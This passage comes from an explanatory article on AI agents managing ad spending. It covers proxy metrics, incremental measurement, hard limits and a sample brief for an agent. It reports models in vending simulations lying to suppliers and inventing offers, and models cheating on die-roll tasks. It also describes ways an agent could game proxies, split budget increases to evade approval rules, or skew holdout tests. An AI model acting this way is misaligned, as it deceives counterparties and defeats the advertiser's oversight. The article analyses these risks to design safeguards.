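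An agent with the right goal also has to read its reports correctly. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 225 questions based on real requests from users of Tencent's ad platform. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76.9% correctly on its first try. It scored 96.8% on the simplest questions, such as looking up yesterday's total cost, but 61.4% on those that required combining several conditions and making a judgment. Models often chose the wrong dates, filters or attribution windows (how long after a click a sale still counts). Newer models may do better, but a wrong attribution window is hard to notice because the answer still looks plausible.

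| System | Objective | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| OMS (Chen and colleagues) | Weighted clicks, conversions and cost | Google's reported conversions, clicks and costs, plus offline tests |
| KP-Agent (Long and colleagues) | Total keyword profit | Profit in replayed data |
| SAGE (Cai and colleagues) | Value won within a budget and CPA limits | Results on a bidding benchmark |
| Agents in AD-Bench (Hu and colleagues) | Correct answers to questions about ads | Correct answers and use of the right tools |

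None of these evaluations measured incremental profit, and no published field trial from 2026 appears to have compared a language-model agent's live campaigns with a holdout.

### Would a real market punish the misconduct?

A fair objection to the vending simulations is that lying has too few consequences in them. Real suppliers check invoices, talk to each other and sue. A real business also has to live with its reputation, while the benchmark ends after a year and counts only the money in the bank. Misleading ads can also break the law, and El and Zou based their check for misrepresentation on an American statute that bans deceptive business practices.

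But punishment for misconduct in real markets often comes slowly. eBay paid its largest affiliate more than $15 million before the fraud case, and an agent judged on this month's results could do a lot of damage before anyone traced it. Some misconduct is never discovered. For example, a supplier may not find out that a competing offer was invented.

Another reply is that a model may behave worse because it knows it is in a simulation, much as an honest person might bluff in a board game. According to TechFeed, Petersson answers that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. The kiosk and the 15 small companies don't settle the question, because they had few sales and the available reports focus on their losses. In July, five days before Andon Labs published the broken agreements, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among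 its recent models. The two used different tests, so both results could be correct.

The wording of the instructions also matters. Few advertisers would tell an agent to do whatever it takes, but a ROAS target alone doesn't rule anything out. Köbis and colleagues tested whether a warning would stop language models from cheating on request. They tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and an outright ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which the company deploying the model writes, or at the end of the user's message.

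GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under every version of the warning. The three other models kept cheating in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, placing any of the three warnings there made most answers honest, except Llama's. Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging because an effective ban has to name the specific misconduct, and someone has to write it for each task.

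An advertiser is in a better position than these experiments suggest, because it usually wants its agent to behave well and would willingly add the ban, but it still has to know what to ban. For example, a rule against inventing offers from rival suppliers, written after the reports on Opus 4.6, might not have stopped Opus 5.5 from inventing price histories.

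## How should the goal be written and checked?

Besides banning specific misconduct, an advertiser can give its agent a better metric to pursue, restrict what the agent can do, and have someone else check the results. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and an agent or a seller can find ways around it.

### Reporting what a sale is worth

Ad platforms usually let an advertiser attach a value to each conversion it reports. Many retailers send the price the customer paid, but they could send the margin they expect to earn because of the ad.

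Suppose a retailer has a 40% margin and an average order of $100, and new customers typically bring in another $25 of margin over the next 12 months. The retailer's holdout tests suggest that the ads caused 60% of the credited sales to new customers but only 20% of those to existing ones.

| | New customer | Existing customer |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $100 | $100 |
| Margin on the order | $40 | $40 |
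| Margin on later purchases | $25 | $0 |
| Share of credited sales the ads caused | 60% | 20% |
| Value to report | $39 | $8 |

An automated bidder given only prices treats the two orders as equal. With the corrected values, it will pay almost five times as much for the new customer. The break-even ROAS also falls from 2.5 to 1 because the values already account for the margin, so the retailer should raise its budget only while each extra dollar of spending adds at least a dollar of value.

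Jay Stampfl, who runs an ad agency, describes a cruder rule in Search Engine Land's *Google, Meta, and the long history of misaligned incentives in paid media*. Two Google representatives proposed that a client with a 50% margin keep spending as long as half its revenue covered the cost of its ads. Stampfl objects that this rule assumes the ads caused every reported sale and ignores that each additional sale costs more than the last.

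Better values take work to maintain. A 20% discount on a $100 item that costs the retailer $60 cuts the margin from $40 to $20, but a system that always reports 40% of the price would report $32. The retailer also has to correct the values when goods are returned. Customers can also game the categories. A regular customer who orders with a new email address looks like a new one and is counted as worth five times as much, and an agent that advertises a first-order discount would encourage customers to do this.

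### Forecasting later purchases

A retailer that tests a campaign for a month doesn't want to wait a year to see whether the new customers return. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early results into a forecast of a later one. For the retailer, the method would have three steps:

1. Use past customers' records to fit a model that predicts 12-month margin from behavior in the first month.
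2. Run a randomized test to measure how the campaign changes first-month behavior.
3. Use the model to convert those changes into 12-month margin.

Suppose the records show that each first-month order predicts $70 of margin over the year, and each newsletter sign-up predicts another $5. If the campaign adds 8 orders and 20 sign-ups per 1,000 people, the forecast margin is 8 × $70 + 20 × $5 = $660. Ads that cost $500 per 1,000 people would then look profitable.

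The forecast depends on three assumptions. The test must be a fair comparison, which randomization ensures. The campaign must affect the year's margin only through the early results in the model, an assumption called surrogacy. And the link between early and later results must be the same for past customers as for the people in the test.

Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training program in California that had nine years of employment data. They set aside the long-term results from one location, Riverside, and forecast them using records from three others. The estimate based on the first six quarters came close to the program's actual effect on average employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement.

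Surrogacy is harder to defend in advertising. Keen runners may sign up for a shoe shop's newsletter and buy a lot of shoes without the newsletter causing any of the purchases. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding makes forecasts too high. In the worst case, a change raises early engagement but reduces the number of customers who stay, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) propose corrections, but these require further assumptions.

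Early results can also stop predicting later purchases if an agent pursues them directly. An agent that offers a free gift for signing up might get 200 sign-ups per 1,000 people, and the model would add $1,000 to the forecast even if nobody who signed up ever bought anything.

### Choosing a proxy by its record

A company with many past experiments can instead check which early measures moved in the same direction as the long-term goal. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, did this at Google. They built each candidate proxy as a weighted average of short-term measures and gave it two scores:

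- Its sensitivity is the share of past experiments in which it changed by a statistically significant amount.
- Its directionality is how closely its changes correlated with long-term changes in the real goal.

Measures that react quickly tend to track the goal less well. A proxy that combines measures is Pareto optimal if no other set of weights would improve either its speed or its tracking of the goal without worsening the other. Software searches for these proxies, and people then choose one.

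Zito and colleagues used 300 experiments on a large recommendation system to choose a proxy for their long-term goal, the number of daily active users. In more than 500 later experiments, the proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term version of the goal. It detected 72% of the significant changes in the long-term goal, compared with 40% for the short-term version. It never pointed in the wrong direction in these experiments, and did so less than 1% of the time in other analyses.

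However, "long-term" here meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, which is too short for a shop whose customers buy twice a year. Few retailers have run 300 experiments. Google also refits the proxy every five or six months and checks it against long-running holdouts.

The best proxy depends on the size of the test as well. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as:

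*Quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)*

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the long-term goal. Signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments, and noise is the random error in the new test (both are variances). Noise shrinks in proportion to the number of people tested. With made-up numbers for two possible proxies:

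| | Adding to a cart | Second purchase within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the goal (r) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Noise / signal in a small test | 0.5 | 8 |
| Quality in a small test | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Noise / signal in a test 16 times as large | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Quality in the larger test | 0.59 | 0.73 |

A small shop might do better with the less faithful measure, because it can't measure second purchases precisely enough. Chou's *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) combines a proxy with the real goal, using weights that depend on the size of the test and the quality of the proxy.

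A simpler option is to use an early reading of the goal itself. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared forecasts of this kind, based on 14 days of data, with 63-day results in 200 Netflix experiments. They report that the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Much of that agreement is easy to reach, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, and always answering "no effect" would have matched those. Their breakdown also implies agreement of at most 92.5%, since 13.5% of the forecasts were significant, compared with 21% of the 63-day results.

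The forecasts identified 65% of the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days, and never recommended one that turned out to be significantly harmful.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The participants agreed that an early reading of the goal is often hard to beat, and that effects rarely change from good to bad over time. But they named two exceptions that matter to retailers: pricing changes, whose effects can reverse in this way, and infrequent purchases, for which early readings work poorly.

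One participant described how a proxy can fail once people pursue it. Suppose past experiments show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could then raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the higher figure would no longer predict activity on day 60. An agent rewarded for the day-7 figure could find the same trick on its own.

### Letting the platform aim for incremental sales

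Meta offers a setting called Incremental Attribution. According to Haus' *Meta Is Changing Its Attribution Settings*, it is meant to focus ads on outcomes that the ads are more likely to have caused. The choice of attribution setting therefore affects who sees the ads as well as what the reports count.

In *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026), Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments, used its clients' tests to compare this setting with the standard one. It measured the incremental return under each setting, not the results that Meta reports.

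| Tests run | Return relative to the standard setting | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 – June 2025 | 0.80 | 0.58–1.10 |
| July 2025 – June 2026 | 1.26 | 1.11–1.43 |

The recent figure is encouraging, but Haus notes that part of the improvement came from a different mix of brands running tests. The recent ratio was 1.38 for brands that sell only directly to consumers and 1.02 for brands that also sell through other channels, so the setting made almost no difference for the latter group.

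A higher return can still be too low to break even. If the standard setting brings our retailer $2.00 of incremental sales per ad dollar, a 26% improvement brings $2.52, just above the $2.50 it needs to break even without counting later purchases. At the low end of the interval, an 11% improvement, the retailer would get $2.22 and lose about 11 cents per ad dollar.

Meta's incremental attribution setting costs little to try, but Meta uses its own model to classify sales as incremental. Seer Interactive's *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution Setting on $1M in Ad Spend* found that 13% of conversions were "non-incremental". That figure relies on Meta's classification, so it can't show whether the classification is right. PPC Land's *Google lowers incrementality testing threshold to $5,000 for advertisers* reports that Google calibrates its attribution partly with incrementality data,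 which raises a similar question. An advertiser using either system needs its own experiment to know whether the system works.

### Limits the agent can't change

An instruction to stay on budget is one of many pieces of text a language model processes. The model may misread it, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a later message that contradicts it, as the model running the newsroom kiosk did when journalists persuaded it to give away its stock. It may also overspend while trying to follow the instruction. An agent told to keep each campaign under $5,000 and the total under $20,000 could open a fifth campaign because a delayed report showed that it had money left. If the payment system enforces the total, it will decline any charge that would exceed $20,000, whatever the model writes.

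*HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to bidding at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Once an hour, a language model chooses settings such as the range of allowed bids and the speed of spending. Ordinary code then forces those settings into fixed ranges. Bids must be between 0.1 and 3 times the target CPA, the pacing rate must be between 0.5 and 1.5, and a bid can typically change by no more than 20% from the previous one. If the model's output is invalid, the code queries the model again up to three times, then returns to the last valid settings. Other software places the bids.

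Wu and colleagues say these limits guarantee that every bid respects the advertiser's budget and cost target, but their live test suggests otherwise. Campaigns that met their cost target accounted for 93.2% of spending, compared with 90.0% under the old system, so campaigns accounting for the other 6.8% missed theirs. A limit on each bid doesn't control how many clicks turn into sales. The 20% limit is also weaker than it looks, because four 20% increases in a row more than double a bid.

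Approval rules have the same weakness. If any budget increase above 10% needs a manager's approval, an agent can make ten increases of 9% and more than double the budget without asking. The rule should cover the total change over a week or a month. Approvals also cause delays, and a manager who receives dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

Brinsa recommends giving each agent permission for a specific job. An agent that monitors campaigns needs only to read data, while one that sets them up should be able to prepare a campaign but not activate it. Any permission to spend should specify which budget it covers and what the limits are. Starting new campaigns paused, as X does, follows the same principle as long as the agent can't activate them itself.

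These limits should apply to the seller too. Stampfl recalls that about six years ago, Google representatives switched on a product that the agency had declined. The campaigns spent much more without getting more conversions. When Stampfl asked for a refund, Google replied that the agency's budget settings allowed the spending. This is only Stampfl's account, but it shows why an advertiser should set its cap at what it intends to spend. Even then, an agent can waste all the money under the cap.

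### Who should measure the results?

Whoever benefits from a good result should not control the test. In a lift study, Meta assigns people to groups and calculates the result itself, according to Meta's *Lift Study*. Google's version, Conversion Lift, isn't open to every account, as Google's *About Conversion Lift* explains. Lift studies are much better evidence than credited sales, but the advertiser has to trust the company selling the ads to run them properly.

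Tests have also become cheaper. Search Engine Journal reports that Google lowered the minimum spending for a test from about $100,000 to $5,000, and that tests can run for 7 to 56 days. But $5,000 of ads that just break even bring our retailer only about 125 orders, which a busy shop may not be able to distinguish from random variation in its sales.

An advertiser can keep more control by switching ads off in randomly chosen regions and counting total orders in its own records, much as eBay did. In September, *Drive profitable growth with new data and measurement tools* (Malhotra, 2026) announced the general release of GeoX, Google's open-source software for running such experiments on any ad platform. Although Google wrote the software, the advertiser can choose the regions, run the analysis and supply the sales figures. However, the advertiser loses sales in the regions where ads are off,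 and the results are often less precise because there are far fewer regions than people.

An agent can undermine even this kind of test. If it moves money from the switched-off regions to the others, the test measures the effect of a larger campaign than usual. If it can edit the order records or decide which sales count, it can change the result directly. And if it tests 40 useless campaigns at the usual 95% confidence level, about one will look significantly profitable by chance. Someone else should therefore choose the regions, hold the records and keep a list of every test, including the ones that failed.

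### What a contract can't cover

An agency paid a percentage of ad spending earns more when its client spends more. If it is instead paid a percentage of the sales credited to its ads, it can earn more by showing them to people who were already about to buy. A fixed fee removes both incentives, but it also leaves the agency with less to gain from doing well.

Paying for incremental sales would match the client's interest more closely, but the payment would depend heavily on luck. At $10 per sale, the agency would earn $4,500 for the 450 incremental sales estimated earlier for the shoe shop, but the confidence interval for that payment runs from $0 to $10,400. An agency would probably want extra pay for taking that risk. A fixed fee with a small bonus based on a full year of tests seems more practical. The contract should also specify who pays for unauthorized changes. When Google's representatives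 switched on the declined product, Stampfl's agency had to reimburse its client.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a goal written for an AI system, like a contract, can't cover every case. People can't foresee every situation, writing more terms takes time, and some things are impossible to measure or verify. Sometimes the parties to a contract deliberately leave a gap because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a flawed objective is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

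Human contracts work despite having gaps because people fill them in. In one of their examples, a worker is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom imply that the worker shouldn't break things, and a worker who does may have to pay for the damage or lose the job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

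Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI systems will need a similar way to consult norms outside their stated objective. They don't recommend programming in a fixed list of values, because the right answer depends on the situation. For example, the vase may not matter if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

An agent selling raincoats might find that its ads do best next to news of a deadly flood. The brief may not forbid this, but a human ad buyer would know not to do it. A current language model probably would too, which is an advantage over the robot in the 2018 paper. But knowing a norm doesn't guarantee following it. The models in the vending simulations lied to suppliers, though they could presumably have explained why that is wrong. An AI agent also has no job or reputation to lose, as a human ad buyer does, so the contract should make the company that runs it pay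 for the damage.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest giving a system information about the results of its work beyond its narrow task. For an advertising agent, this could include complaints, returned goods and repeat purchases. This information would help it detect some of the harm that its target doesn't measure.

### A sample brief

The retailer with the 40% margin might give its agent this brief:

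| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Earn as much margin as possible from sales that the ads cause, including repeat purchases within 12 months, after paying for the ads. |
| Proxy | Bid on the values our finance team sends. A typical order is currently worth $39 from a new customer and $8 from an existing one. These values expire on March 31, 2027. Don't try to raise the ROAS in the platforms' reports for its own sake. |
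| Exclusions | Don't advertise on searches for our name or to recent visitors to our site, except in a test. Use only approved websites. Don't offer discounts, make health claims, invent facts, or agree on prices or bids with competitors. |
| Limits | Our payment system stops all ad spending at $30,000 a month. New campaigns start paused, and only the marketing manager can activate them or raise a budget. You can pause any campaign and move up to 10% of the total budget between campaigns in any seven days. You have no access to sales records, conversion settings or user permissions. |
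| Tests | Each quarter, our finance team switches off all ads for four weeks in randomly chosen regions and compares total orders. Don't move those regions' budget elsewhere. If the ads earn less than they cost, counting expected repeat purchases, we will halve the budget. |
| When to ask | Ask the marketing manager before trying a new country or type of audience, when a platform's representative suggests a change, or when the cost per new customer halves or doubles within a week. Also ask if this brief doesn't cover a case and a mistake could cost more than $500 or embarrass us. If marketing and finance disagree, the finance director decides. |

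The limits in the fourth row work only if the retailer also builds them into its payment system and account permissions.

The proxy could still fail, because 60% is an average across all new customers. Some groups of new customers are more likely than others to buy without the ads, and they may well be the cheapest to win. If the agent shifts toward a group in which the ads cause only 20% of sales, each order is worth 20% of $65, or $13, but the bidder still pays up to $39. At that price, $30,000 buys about 770 orders worth $10,000 in total, so the retailer loses $20,000 a month while its reports show it breaking even.

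The quarterly test might not detect this. Leaving repeat purchases aside, $30,000 of ads has to bring in $75,000 of sales to break even. If the retailer sells $2 million of goods a month, that is a difference of less than 4% between regions, which the weather or a local event could also cause. A misleading result might then lead to halving a good campaign's budget or leaving a bad campaign's budget intact.

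The forecast of $25 in later margin is another weak point, because it is based on past customers and the agent may attract new ones who never return. The retailer would need most of a year to find out. The last row of the brief works only if the agent recognizes when the brief doesn't cover a case.
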